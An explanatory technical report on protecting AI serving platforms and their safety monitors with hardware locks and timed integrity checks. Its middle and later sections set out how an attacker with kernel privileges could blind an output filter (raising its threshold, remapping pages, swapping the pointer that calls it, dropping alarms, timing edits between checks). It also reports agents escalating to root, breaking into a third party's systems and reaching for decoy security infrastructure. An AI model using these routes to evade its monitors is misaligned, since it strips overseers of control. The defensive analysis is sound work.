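# Hardware-Enforced Integrity Monitoring for AI Serving Platforms and What It Can Protect

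## The parts of an AI serving platform and who might alter them

An AI serving platform is the hardware and software that load a trained model and answer requests with it. Most platforms also run software that watches the model, such as filters that screen prompts and replies, or classifiers that look for an AI agent overstepping its task. Such software or circuitry is called a monitor if it raises an alarm or intervenes. Hardware-enforced integrity monitoring uses hardware to stop people and programs from altering the monitors and the rest of the platform without authorization or, failing that, to expose the alteration soon afterwards. Engineers mainly do this by making a region of memory read-only, so that the hardware refuses any write to it, and by having a timer start regular checks of the memory's contents.

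A monitor alone is not enough, because an intruder can edit a filter so that it approves everything. The edited filter raises no alarms, but neither does a sound filter when there is nothing to flag, so the lack of alarms doesn't reveal the change. The filter has to be checked from somewhere the intruder can't reach. Where that might be depends on the platform's parts and on who the intruder is.

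### One request, from gateway to log

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the prompt "The capital of France is" through vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. The large AI companies run their own equivalents, which probably differ more in their details than in their overall structure.

In a commercial service, the request first reaches a gateway, a program that checks the caller's credentials and limits how many requests each account may send. The request then goes through an input filter. Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the reply. OpenAI has described a two-stage check for biological misuse, in which a fast classifier identifies the topic and a slower reasoning model decides whether the user may see the response. Both descriptions come from *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models.

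The server then splits the prompt into tokens, the numbered word fragments a model processes, and sends them to the copy of the engine with the lightest load. In vLLM, a waiting request adds four times as much to the load as a running one. The engine's scheduler chooses which requests to include in the next step of computation and reserves memory for their KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the engine doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

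The inference engine runs the model on the GPU, the processor that does the arithmetic. The GPU's memory holds the weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which a worker process loads once at start-up. If a model is too big for one GPU, it is split among several workers, each holding a slice of the weights. On a single server, these workers read instructions from a queue in shared memory. The engine generates the reply one token at a time until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches its length limit.

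An output filter checks the reply as the model generates it. Anthropic's filter scores the reply token by token and halts generation when the score crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind has put probes on Gemini, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations instead of its text, so part of that monitoring depends on data from inside the engine. A model that works as an agent can also run commands and call other programs, and those tool calls need screening too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that misalignment monitoring covers all tool-using inference in the external deployment and uses significant compute. Finally, the platform logs the exchange and the filters' decisions.

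### What there is to protect

An asset is a component of the platform whose alteration, theft or loss would do harm. The walkthrough above covers most assets, but a few are below or outside the path of any single request.

| Asset | Where it sits | What an alteration could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | GPU memory during service, storage otherwise | Change or ruin the model's answers |
| Engine and scheduler code | Main memory and GPU memory | Route requests around the filters, change replies |
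| KV cache | Mostly GPU memory | Corrupt the context from which the model answers |
| Filters and other monitors | Main memory, GPU memory or a separate device | Let forbidden traffic through without an alarm |
| Configuration, such as alarm thresholds and agents' permissions | Files and main memory | Loosen the rules while every program stays intact |
| Operating system and hypervisor | Main memory | Give control of everything that runs above them |
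| Firmware of the server board, network card and GPU | Chips on each device | Act underneath the operating system, survive its reinstallation |
| Keys and credentials | Key server, main memory | Lock out the owner, or admit someone else |
| Build environment and approved fingerprints of software | Outside the serving platform | Make altered code look approved |
| Logs | Storage | Remove the traces of everything above |

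People tend to overlook two parts of the platform, firmware and the build environment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a report that each Nvidia GPU contains between 10 and 40 small processor cores for its own management, and the code on those cores is part of the platform too. The build environment is where developers turn source code into the programs that servers run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) calls it an "extremely fruitful target", because code that an attacker inserts there reaches the server with all the required approvals.

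The weights differ from the other parts in size and in how little they change. A single deployment may serve millions of requests from the same weights (*CloakLM*, 2026), and they stay in GPU memory throughout. The KV cache changes the most, since the engine rewrites it at every step.

### Terms

Integrity means that something has not been changed without authority. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on an image classifier in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. The attack broke integrity without stealing anything. Confidentiality means that nobody can read something without authority. Stealing a copy of the weights breaks confidentiality but does not change the model's answers. Availability means that the service works when its users need it, and anyone who can cut the power can stop the service. Monitors also need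 availability, because a stopped monitor raises no alarms.

Software runs at different privilege levels. An application, such as the output filter, can normally access only its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can change the memory of every application, including the filter's. A hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual machines and can change the memory of each machine's kernel, unless special hardware prevents this. Firmware, the software stored in a device's chips, starts before all of these and can interfere with them. An attacker can also compromise a kernel after it starts. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running language models on phones, assumes that the kernel is sound at boot but that an attacker may later exploit a bug in it and could then modify arbitrary pages of memory.

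Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write main memory without involving the processor. A network card, for example, can place an arriving prompt straight into a buffer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that network cards can also read an AI chip's own memory through DMA. An IOMMU is hardware that limits which memory a device can reach this way. With the right settings, it confines the network card to the prompt buffer, so the card cannot overwrite the filter's code.

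A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system, so it can run a firewall for the server, for example, without using the server's processor. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board for remote administration. It works even when the server is off, so a technician in another city can use it to switch the machine on. Both are out-of-band, meaning that they run on hardware separate from the system they serve, which makes them attractive to attackers as well as good places for a monitor. The BMC's own configuration also needs protection. *nvidia-pcm* (2026) describes configuration software for the BMCs of NVIDIA servers. The software keeps the configuration files in a read-only firmware image but still relies on an identity chip on the board that someone with physical access might alter.

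A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of data, and changing a single bit of the data produces a very different hash. vLLM uses hashes to recognise text it has already processed. It hashes each block of 16 tokens together with the hash of the previous block, so changing a word at the start of a prompt changes every hash after it. For an integrity check, an engineer stores a reference hash of the approved filter code. If a later hash doesn't match it, the code has changed.

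The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a protection to hold. For the filter check, it includes the code that computes the hash, the memory that holds the reference, the clock that starts the comparison and the path that carries the alarm. The root of trust is the small piece of hardware beneath all the other parts that everyone assumes is correct. One example is a security chip on the server board that records which software the machine booted and signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip.

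A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrator cannot read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism, in which an encryption engine encrypts data entering memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it has loaded. A key server can compare the hashes in that statement with the approved ones and release the key to the weights only if they match.

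### Who might alter it, and from where they start

An outside intruder starts with a network connection and perhaps a stolen password. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, cites figures from the security firm Pillar Security, whose decoy servers drew about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days; the shortest way in is a leaked credential, which attackers first used nine minutes after getting it. Intruders can also get in through compromised software. In March 2026, Lee reports, a criminal group planted a credential stealer in builds of the security scanner Trivy and of LiteLLM, a library that many companies use as their gateway to language models. Operators who installed an affected build put the group's code on their own platforms.

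Another tenant is a paying customer with an ordinary account who shares a scheduler, a cache and a GPU with other customers. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) tested open-source engines for valid requests that cause other people's requests to return corrupted output, slow down badly or fail, with no error on the server. The tenant in these tests has no special access, but can't choose a victim or control how the output is corrupted. A tenant who rents a virtual machine on the same host gets closer to the hardware and can try Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory row by rapidly and repeatedly accessing the neighbouring rows.

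Administrators and cloud operators already have much of the access that an intruder would need to gain. *CloakLM* describes how a company that rents GPUs keeps control of its software but gives up physical control of the machines, and *OpenPcc* (2026) adds that the host of a virtual machine can examine its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example that doesn't involve attacking a server. Someone takes over the model owner's administrator account at the cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits one policy so that the key service accepts a new caller, and decrypts the weights. The same account could presumably approve an altered filter. TEEs exist largely to shut out administrators and cloud operators, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the host administrator among those its confidential computing blocks from decrypted memory. But the operator can still power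 the machine off or block its network.

Someone with physical access to the board may be a data-centre technician, a burglar or a person in the supply chain who handles the server before its owner does. Rahaman and colleagues list glitches in the voltage or clock signal, electromagnetic pulses and lasers among the ways to flip bits in memory. Much of the literature excludes physical attacks. *FlexServe* puts them out of scope, and NVIDIA lists them among the things its confidential computing doesn't stop.

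An AI agent starts inside the platform, with an account, tools and permission to run commands, often at machine speed and for hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats unauthorized actions by the model as a route to serious harm separate from misuse by people, and gives evidence on both the ability and the inclination to take such actions. In expert-led tests, Astra combined several flaws it had found in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user account to root, the account that may do anything. Earlier, agents working on a hacking exercise called ExploitGym had broken into a third party's systems, which OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then built a test with decoys in the surrounding security infrastructure. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's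 result is encouraging, but a platform has to stay secure with whatever model its owner loads next, and models will continue to be able to get to root.

Specialists outside the AI companies share the worry. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work, and the threat of AI systems attacking their own hosting infrastructure came fifth for cost-effectiveness. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell security testing or oversight of agents, as the paper discloses.)

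Attackers can move beyond these starting positions. An intruder with a stolen administrator password has the same access as an administrator, and so does an agent that has reached root. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore assume that attackers control everything outside the TEE, regardless of how they got in.

### Why the monitor should run somewhere else

Suppose the output filter and an agent's workspace run on one server under one kernel, and an attacker, human or AI, gains control of that kernel. The attacker could kill the filter, but a missing process is fairly easy to spot. A more careful attacker could leave the filter running and raise its alarm threshold, which may be a single number in memory. The attacker could also falsify the filter's input without changing its memory, because programs get their information about files, network traffic and other programs from the kernel, and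 a compromised kernel can return clean copies. Or the kernel could let the filter work correctly but drop its alarms before they reach the network card. The list of running programs looks normal after any of these last three attacks.

A guard inside the kernel doesn't solve this, because it has no more privilege than the attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that another kernel module could disable or bypass software that isolates one process from others.

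The problem is much older than language models. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* describes a bad choice between two places to put a detector. A detector on the host can monitor what the host's software is doing but is easy to attack, while a detector on the network is harder to attack but can monitor little. They moved the detector into the hypervisor, where it could inspect the virtual machine from outside. Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004), in *Copilot*, put theirs on a coprocessor, which is separate from the processor that runs the host's software. Copilot required no changes to that software, and they expected it to work correctly even with the host's kernel thoroughly compromised.

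Separating a monitor from the system it watches has drawbacks. A monitor in the hypervisor can't protect against a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor. A coprocessor can read the host's memory, but it usually can't block an instruction before it takes effect, so it finds damage afterward. It is also another computer with its own software. A filter that is itself a sizeable language model won't fit on a small security chip, but a small monitor can still watch a large asset from outside. To monitor weights, Rahaman and colleagues propose counters inside the AI chip that track statistics of the model's activations. The counters take up less than 4% of the chip's area and are designed to avoid being exposed to attack in the way the weights are.

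For each protection of an asset in the table, the evidence must show which programs, devices, firmware and key holders can still write to that asset. It must also show who would notice such a write, how soon, and through what path outside the writer's control.

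## How hardware makes a region of memory read-only

Engineers can make memory read-only in several ways, which differ mainly in who can make it writable again. Nobody can rewrite code built into a chip at the factory. The operating system can instantly remove the read-only setting on an ordinary memory page, and so can an attacker who controls the operating system.

### The locks, from hardest to softest

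A factory fixes the contents of mask ROM in the chip's physical layout, and the chip has no circuit for changing them. Apple's processors begin every start-up from a memory of this kind, the Boot ROM, whose code Apple (2026) calls immutable and implicitly trusted. Customers have to trust the designer to have got that code right, because a bug in it lasts as long as the chip does. Mask ROM suits a small amount of start-up code, but not a filter that its developers retrain every few weeks. (A chipmaker could also build a model's weights into silicon, and would then need a new chip for each new model.)

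A fuse is a bit that can be changed only once. Manufacturers use fuses to store values they set after making the chip, such as its serial number or a hash of the public key used to verify its firmware. Whoever programs the fuses has to burn in the right values and then disable further programming, because an attacker could otherwise blow the remaining fuses and corrupt those values.

Server boards keep their firmware in flash memory, which is rewritable so that owners can install updates. Some flash chips have a pin that blocks writes while the board holds it at a fixed voltage. If the board permanently wires the pin to that voltage, software can't lift the protection, though a technician with the right tools can. Other boards use lock bits, which the firmware sets early in each start-up and only a restart clears. The owner then relies on the firmware to set every lock before it runs anyone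 else's code.

The kernel and the filter run from main memory, which has to be writable while the machine loads them. Every access to main memory goes through a circuit called the memory controller. After loading, the start-up software can give the controller a range of addresses to protect, and the controller blocks writes to that range until the next restart. If the designers also locked the settings for this protection, nobody can remove it while the machine is running. The start-up software has to be trustworthy, because it determines what goes into the range.

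The two weakest locks use page tables. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, and the processor looks up the physical location in a page table, which also records whether a program may read, write or execute each page (typically 4 kilobytes). The kernel maintains these tables. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor maintains a second set that translates the addresses from the kernel's tables, and a write to memory succeeds only if both sets allow it. A rootkit, which is malware with the kernel's privileges, can edit the kernel's tables but, as Quarkslab explains, the virtualised operating system can't access the hypervisor's. Only the hypervisor can remove a lock in its own tables, so the owner must trust its code and everyone who can control it, which may include a cloud operator.

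Without a hypervisor, only the kernel's page permissions protect the memory, and they don't stop the kernel itself. Thistle, a security vendor, describes a scheme in which a kernel module holds decrypted model weights and gives approved programs a read-only view of them. Thistle warns that a privileged attacker can bypass the approval check entirely unless the owner turns on secure boot, mandatory kernel module signing and several other restrictions.

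A write lock on main memory doesn't stop Rowhammer, because that attack never sends a write to the protected address.

### What the machine loads before the lock closes

A lock preserves whatever the region contains when it closes, malware included. Secure boot is the usual way to control what goes in. On a recent iPhone, it works like this:

1. The processor runs the code in the Boot ROM, which includes Apple's root public key.
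2. That code checks Apple's signature on iBoot, the bootloader, and runs iBoot only if the signature is valid.
3. iBoot checks the kernel in the same way and then starts it.

If iBoot fails its check, the phone enters recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings. A Mac has an extra stage that also verifies and loads firmware for the storage, display and Thunderbolt controllers.

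Measured boot keeps a record of what the machine loads but doesn't stop anything. Before a stage runs, the stage before it computes its hash and sends the hash to a security chip. The chip has a register that software can extend but not overwrite. For each stage it computes

$$R_{new} = H(R_{old} \,\|\, H(stage)),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. As with vLLM's hashes of prompt blocks, a change to an early stage changes every later value. The register returns to its starting value only at a restart. The chip later signs the final value as its attestation. The owner has to trust the code that makes the first measurement, since it could report the hash of an approved bootloader and run a different one.

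Secure boot blocks an unsigned filter, but it may accept last year's filter if the signature is still valid. Measured boot would record that the machine had loaded last year's version, although someone has to check the record and act on it.

Apple uses both on Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that run models too large for its phones and laptops. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, only authorized and measured code can execute on a PCC server. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose measurements match a publicly logged release can read it.

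Neither method finds bugs in approved software. The first ordinary program to start on a PCC server is darwin-init, which runs as root and downloads, unpacks and installs software packages. Cyber Security News reports that researchers at Sentry Security found that it chose how to unpack a file by checking only the first four bytes. A crafted archive could then write files into the server's writable storage. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, states only that someone in a privileged position on the network might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple has since fixed the flaw, but before the fix an affected server would have passed its boot checks because Apple had signed the flawed version of darwin-init.

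### Apple's Kernel Integrity Protection

Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes Kernel Integrity Protection (KIP), which prevents changes to the kernel in main memory. iBoot loads the kernel and its extensions, such as drivers, into a physical region that the memory controller reserves for them. After start-up, the controller blocks writes to that region.

That alone would not stop an attacker from writing new code somewhere else and getting the processor to run it with the kernel's privileges. KIP therefore also sets up the processor's memory management unit, which performs the page-table lookups, to prevent privileged code from running outside the region and to prevent writable mappings inside it. The hardware then locks these settings, so even the kernel can't reverse them. A similar mechanism protects the firmware of coprocessors, including the Secure Enclave, the part of the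 chip that stores keys.

KIP protects whatever iBoot put in the region, including any malicious kernel extension the Mac's owner approved. If the owner allows third-party kernel extensions, iBoot checks their hash against one in a locally signed policy file, then places them in memory beside the kernel before locking the whole area.

KIP also covers only kernel and driver code. It doesn't protect a filter that runs as an ordinary application, or the data that the kernel changes as it works. On newer chips, Apple guards the page tables with the Secure Page Table Monitor (SPTM), a small program with more privilege than the kernel. A companion program with less privilege controls which code may run, and Apple designed the pair so that breaking into the companion doesn't automatically defeat the monitor. Apple says the SPTM doesn't rely on trust in the kernel even during early boot, before KIP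 locks the region. The pair also ensures that all code is signed on phones and tablets, but not on macOS, because people expect a Mac to run any program. A Mac's page tables would therefore be protected, but an unsigned filter could still run.

In *Modern iOS Security Features*, Steffin and Classen (2025) reverse-engineered the monitor. They found that it assigns each page of physical memory a type that no other component can change, and that rules based on these types separate parts of the system from one another. They conclude that compromising the kernel no longer immediately threatens the system at its highest level of trust. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside Apple, though it is mostly an analysis of the design and not a record of attacks the design withstood.

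The PCC servers that Apple builds itself almost certainly use KIP. Apple says they have Apple silicon and the same hardware security technologies as an iPhone, and names the Secure Enclave and Secure Boot as examples. That they also include KIP is an inference from the choice of chip.

The protection of applications on these servers is better documented. All code must be on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server, and the Secure Enclave loads the list in a way that prevents changes while the server is running. This also rules out compiling new code at runtime, which many inference engines do to speed up their models. Apple protects the integrity of code and model files the same way it protects the Mac's system volume, with a root hash that covers the whole file system. This protects the weights as the server reads them from storage, but it doesn't show that anything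 locks them once they are in memory.

KIP can't protect the newest PCC servers, because they don't have Apple's memory controller. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also run PCC in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. These servers use Intel's and NVIDIA's confidential computing together with Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by different vendors. Apple also counts the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base, so it doesn't assume that the TEE will keep out a malicious host.

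Outsiders can check some of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on a server, and provides researchers with a virtual machine that runs the PCC software. But Apple had to adapt the boot process and the kernel for that virtual machine, so it isn't well suited to testing a lock in a physical memory controller.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested the live service from the user's side and found that the servers' behaviour differed from the published source code. In that code, the server checks the signature on one of the user's access tokens, but the live servers still answered when the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros. An attacker would still have needed another valid token, so this didn't open the service to everyone. It does mean that reading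 the published source is not enough to establish which checks a server performs.

### Microsoft's hypervisor-protected kernel

Most AI servers run Linux, but Microsoft has documented in unusual detail how Windows uses a hypervisor's page tables. Microsoft's *Introducing Kernel Data Protection* (2020) explains that the hypervisor splits one computer into two environments, one for the normal Windows kernel and its drivers and the other for a much smaller secure kernel. Only the secure kernel can request that the hypervisor change the protection of the normal kernel's memory. Microsoft enables this arrangement by default on most Windows 11 devices.

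Hypervisor-protected code integrity (HVCI) uses the hypervisor's page tables to protect code. It never lets unsigned memory in the normal kernel become executable, and no page can be writable and executable at once. A rootkit can mark a page of driver code as writable in the kernel's tables, but the hypervisor's tables still block the write. The processor then hands control to the hypervisor, which reports an access violation to Windows, which usually crashes.

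HVCI does not protect data. Microsoft had seen attackers exploit this gap by loading a driver with a valid signature and a known bug, and using the bug to edit the data structures that hold Windows' code-signing policy. They could then install an unsigned driver. Kernel Data Protection (KDP) lets developers make such data read-only.

In the static form of KDP, a driver asks Windows to lock a section of its own data. The normal kernel brings the pages into memory and marks them read-only in its page tables. The secure kernel then records the physical pages and has the hypervisor make them read-only as well. The lock covers the whole section even if the driver asked for less, so developers have to store changeable values elsewhere. Because the normal kernel carries out the early steps, KDP can't help if an attacker already controls that kernel when the driver makes its request.

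In the dynamic form, a driver supplies data and the secure kernel copies it into a page from its own pool, which the normal kernel can read but not write. Each allocation carries a tag and a number called a cookie, which let a driver check that nobody has replaced its pointer with one to another allocation. Developers can request an allocation that they can later free or modify, though Microsoft warns that this reduces security.

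The version of KDP that Microsoft described in 2020 locked the physical page but not the kernel's page table, which maps a virtual address to that page. An attacker could therefore point the virtual address at a different page with different contents. The secure kernel checked for this only periodically, so a driver might read false data until the next check. Windows Server 2025 has since added hypervisor-enforced paging translation, which protects the mapping itself on processors that support the feature.

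These protections all depend on the secure kernel and the hypervisor. The secure kernel is small, but it can still have vulnerabilities. In *Analysis of Windows Secure Kernel security bugs*, Jagt reports a previously unknown one and explains how an attacker could exploit the ability to write to the secure kernel's memory.

### Devices and GPU memory

The processor uses its page tables only for its own reads and writes. When a network card uses DMA, it sends an address towards main memory without going through those tables, so a page that is read-only to every program may still be writable to the card. An attacker who controls the kernel can therefore overwrite the filter's code by configuring the card to write the next packet there.

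An IOMMU restricts devices' direct memory access (DMA) by giving them their own page tables. Apple's chips have a separate IOMMU for each device that can use DMA, and the machine halts if a device tries to access memory that the system hasn't mapped for it. A memory-controller lock probably blocks a network card's writes too, since they also reach the controller, but a lock in the hypervisor's page tables needs an IOMMU to block them.

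On many machines the kernel programs the IOMMU, so an attacker with the kernel's privileges can map the filter's page for the network card. The IOMMU's tables therefore need an owner at least as privileged as the lock's owner, so if a hypervisor owns the lock, it should own the tables too. Steffin and Classen list IOMMU identifiers and permissions among the SPTM's contents, so Apple seems to have given it a role in this. The system also has to turn on the IOMMU before any device can start a transfer, or a malicious card could alter the kernel during start-up.

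GPUs have page tables too, and on NVIDIA's GPUs the driver on the host largely manages them. In the published source code of NVIDIA's Linux kernel driver, the functions that build GPU page table entries include a read-only setting. The driver could make the weights read-only to programs on the GPU, but whoever controls the kernel the driver runs in could make them writable again. Confidential computing moves the driver into a protected virtual machine, so the cloud operator can no longer do this, but the customer's own kernel still can. Some of the driver's work also runs as firmware on the GPU, so the owner has to trust that code as well.

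NVIDIA doesn't appear to document an equivalent of KIP for GPU memory that would keep the weights read-only until a restart, even if the driver tried to change them. This is a serious gap for an AI platform because the weights, its largest asset, are in that memory whenever they are in use.

### An attempt to patch a filter

Suppose a small output filter runs as a Windows driver (KDP is for drivers and other kernel software) and an attacker has gained the normal kernel's privileges. The attacker wants to get forbidden replies through without setting off an alarm. The table shows the outcome of four attempts, assuming the hypervisor also controls the IOMMU and KDP works as it did in 2020.

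| Attempt | Kernel's page permissions only | With HVCI | With HVCI and KDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the filter's code | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Overwrite the alarm threshold | Works | Works | Fails |
| Point the threshold's address at another page | Works | Works | Works until the next periodic check |
| Overwrite the pointer that calls the filter | Works | Works | Fails only if the developer locked the pointer too |

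The attacker first tries to overwrite the start of the filter's code with instructions that return "approved", but HVCI blocks the write. Writing the new instructions to an empty data page doesn't help, because the page is unsigned and HVCI prevents it from executing. The attacker can't use a network card to write the patch either, because the IOMMU blocks it.

Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.8 and the attacker wants to change it to 1.1, a score that no reply can reach. HVCI does not block the write, because programs write to data all the time. The write fails only if the developer put the threshold in a section that KDP locks, and even then the attacker can edit the kernel's page table so that the filter reads 1.1 from a different page of memory.

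Finally, the serving engine finds the filter through a pointer, an address stored in memory. The attacker replaces it with the address of a harmless function that is already on the machine and always returns "approved". Every instruction is still signed and unmodified, but the filter never runs. Locking the pointer with KDP blocks this, but the engine may find that pointer through a second one, which must then be locked too. The chain has to end at an address in locked code or data.

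Pointer authentication, available on Apple's chips, is another defence against the pointer attack. The processor uses a secret key to attach a short signature to a pointer, then checks the signature before the pointer is used. For some pointers, the signature also depends on where the pointer is stored, so a copy placed elsewhere fails the check. According to Apple's documentation, ordinary function pointers are signed with a fixed value of zero instead of the location. An attacker may therefore be able to overwrite the pointer to the filter with a copy of a validly signed pointer to another function. Pointers in C++ method tables are better protected because their signatures depend on both the location and the method's name.

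Security researchers have reported attacks on real products that change only data. In May 2026, Apple fixed a kernel flaw that the security company Calif had found with the help of Anthropic's Claude. According to Private DevOps (2026), Calif describes a data-only attack that gained higher privileges on Apple's M5 chip, while Apple says in its notice only that an app might crash the system.

### Changing what the hardware has locked

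Operators may need to change a filter to fix a bug, retrain a classifier, or respond to a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards). With KIP, new kernel code requires a restart. KDP is less rigid, but by default Windows crashes if someone tries to unload a driver with a locked section. A developer can set a flag that permits unloading, and Windows then removes the protection when it unloads the driver.

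Restarting a server on a serving platform is slow because the server has to finish its current requests or hand them over, boot, reload the weights and rebuild its KV cache. Operators can restart a few servers at a time to keep the service up, but the old and new filters then run side by side for a while. During that period, whoever checks attestations has to accept both hashes, and they have to remember to stop accepting the old one afterward.

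Some changes can't wait for that. One option is to lock the code and have it read settings from a separate file signed by the operator. An attacker with the kernel's privileges can overwrite the file but can't forge the signature. After the filter reads the threshold from the file, its copy needs protection too. Apple's kernel uses a related method for data that must change occasionally. According to ironPeak, a single function briefly makes a protected page writable, writes to it and makes it read-only again, while the SPTM blocks all other changes. An attacker then has to misuse that function, which is harder than writing to memory directly but still possible.

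Signatures also don't expire on their own, so an attacker who can't forge an update may still be able to install an old one that has a valid signature and a known bug. This is called a rollback attack. The standard defence is a hardware counter that can only go up. Each release carries a version number, and the boot code rejects any release whose number is lower than the counter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists such counters among the components that hardware for overseeing AI would need. Once the counter advances, operators can't return to the old version if the new one turns out to be faulty, so they will probably want to run a release for a while before advancing it. A counter that uses fuses also runs out eventually.

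A counter can reflect only the releases that have reached the machine. Apple gives the example of a computer whose recorded security epoch is 1, and which accepts software from epoch 2 even though the current epoch is 5. Macs in their default mode therefore request a fresh signature from an Apple server whenever they install an operating system. The signature works only on that particular processor, and the server can refuse to sign outdated software. To stop someone from restoring an older, looser security policy, a Mac also compares a value in the policy file with one in secure storage. A person must hold down the power button to switch to a looser policy, which prevents malware from making the change. This requirement is sensible for a desktop computer but awkward in a data centre with thousands of machines.

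All these defences assume that anyone who can sign releases is honest. Someone who signs a malicious filter can make the hardware protect it as firmly as a good one. Apple addresses this in PCC with the public log, from which nobody can remove a release without detection. Apple has promised to publish the software for each entry within 90 days. A malicious release would therefore leave evidence, but it could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

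## How timed integrity checks work and what they miss

A write lock can fail without anyone noticing. Rowhammer bypasses it, and a hypervisor bug may let an attacker reopen the hypervisor's page tables. A timed integrity check compares the contents of a protected region of memory with a known-good value, at times set by a clock that the checked software doesn't control. The check can't prevent a change, but it can expose one however the attacker made it.

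### One round of checking

Suppose the code of an output filter sits in a read-only region of main memory. One round of checking goes like this:

1. A hardware timer fires and starts the checker, a small trusted program that runs with more privilege than the kernel or on a separate processor.
2. The checker reads every byte of the region and computes a hash.
3. It compares the result with the reference hash of the approved filter.
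4. If the two match, it reports success and sets the timer for the next round. If they differ, it raises an alarm or stops the service.

The attacker must not be able to control the clock, the checker, the reference hash or the alarm channel, because control of any one of them is enough to defeat the check. An attacker who controls the clock can postpone the next check forever. If the reference hash is in ordinary memory, the attacker can replace it with the hash of the altered filter. An attacker who controls the network driver can discard the alarm, so the checker should also report successful checks, so that operators can treat a missing report as a sign of possible tampering.

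The checker is hard to isolate because it has to find the filter. If it uses the kernel's page tables, the kernel can point the filter's addresses at a clean copy during the scan and then switch back. Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues describe published attacks of this kind in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*. A checker that reads fixed physical addresses can also be fooled, because the kernel can remap the filter's address to an altered page, as it could with the 2020 version of KDP. The checker therefore has to verify the filter's address translations as well as its contents.

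Who decides when a check happens also matters. In much of the research on small devices, a remote computer triggers each check by requesting a hash. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, point out that malware on the device can detect the request and erase itself before the scan begins. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, in *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement*, have the device start the measurements itself, so no request reveals that a check is coming.

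### The odds of catching a temporary change

An attacker may need to disable the filter only briefly. Transient tampering is an alteration that the attacker tries to undo before the next check, and the chance of catching it depends on how the checks are spaced.

Suppose they come at a fixed interval $T$ and the attacker alters the filter for a time $d$, starting at a random moment. The time left until the next check is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to $T$. The check catches the alteration if that time is shorter than $d$, so

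$$P_{fixed} = \frac{d}{T} \quad \text{for } d \le T,$$

and any longer alteration is certain to meet a check. But an attacker who knows the schedule won't start at random. By starting just after one check and finishing just before the next, the attacker can reduce the chance to zero for any $d$ shorter than $T$.

Random spacing takes away this advantage. The checker can draw each wait from an exponential distribution with mean $T$, for which the chance of a check in the next instant is always the same, however long ago the last one was. Divide the alteration into $n$ short slices. Each slice contains a check with probability of about $d/(nT)$, so the chance that none of them does is $(1 - d/(nT))^n$. As the slices get shorter, this approaches $e^{-d/T}$, which gives

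$$P_{random} = 1 - e^{-d/T}.$$

| Length of the alteration | Fixed interval, random start | Fixed interval, attacker knows the schedule | Exponential waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 T | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.1 T | 10% | 0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 T | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| 0.9 T | 90% | 0% | 59% |
| 2 T | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Exponentially distributed waits between checks do somewhat worse against an attacker who is guessing, but far better against one who doesn't have to guess. Splitting the work into several short alterations doesn't help the attacker, because the chance of escaping detection depends only on the alterations' total length.

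Random waits can still leave an attacker a safe period. If the waits vary evenly between half of $T$ and one and a half times $T$, an attacker who sees a check finish is safe for half of $T$. Putting an upper limit on exponential waits does not help the attacker. With a limit of three times the mean, the checker does about 5% more scans, and the attacker's best moment to start is still right after a check, when the odds are the same as without the limit.

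All of these formulas assume that the attacker can't tell when a scan is starting. An attacker who notices the extra memory traffic or a pause in the processor may have time to restore the filter before the checker reaches the altered page.

### A 50 MB monitor

Suppose the filter's code and fixed data take up 50 MB, the checker can read 10 GB per second, and the server answers 200 requests per second. One scan takes 5 ms. At one scan per second, the checker is busy 0.5% of the time, and the server answers 200 requests between the start of one scan and the start of the next.

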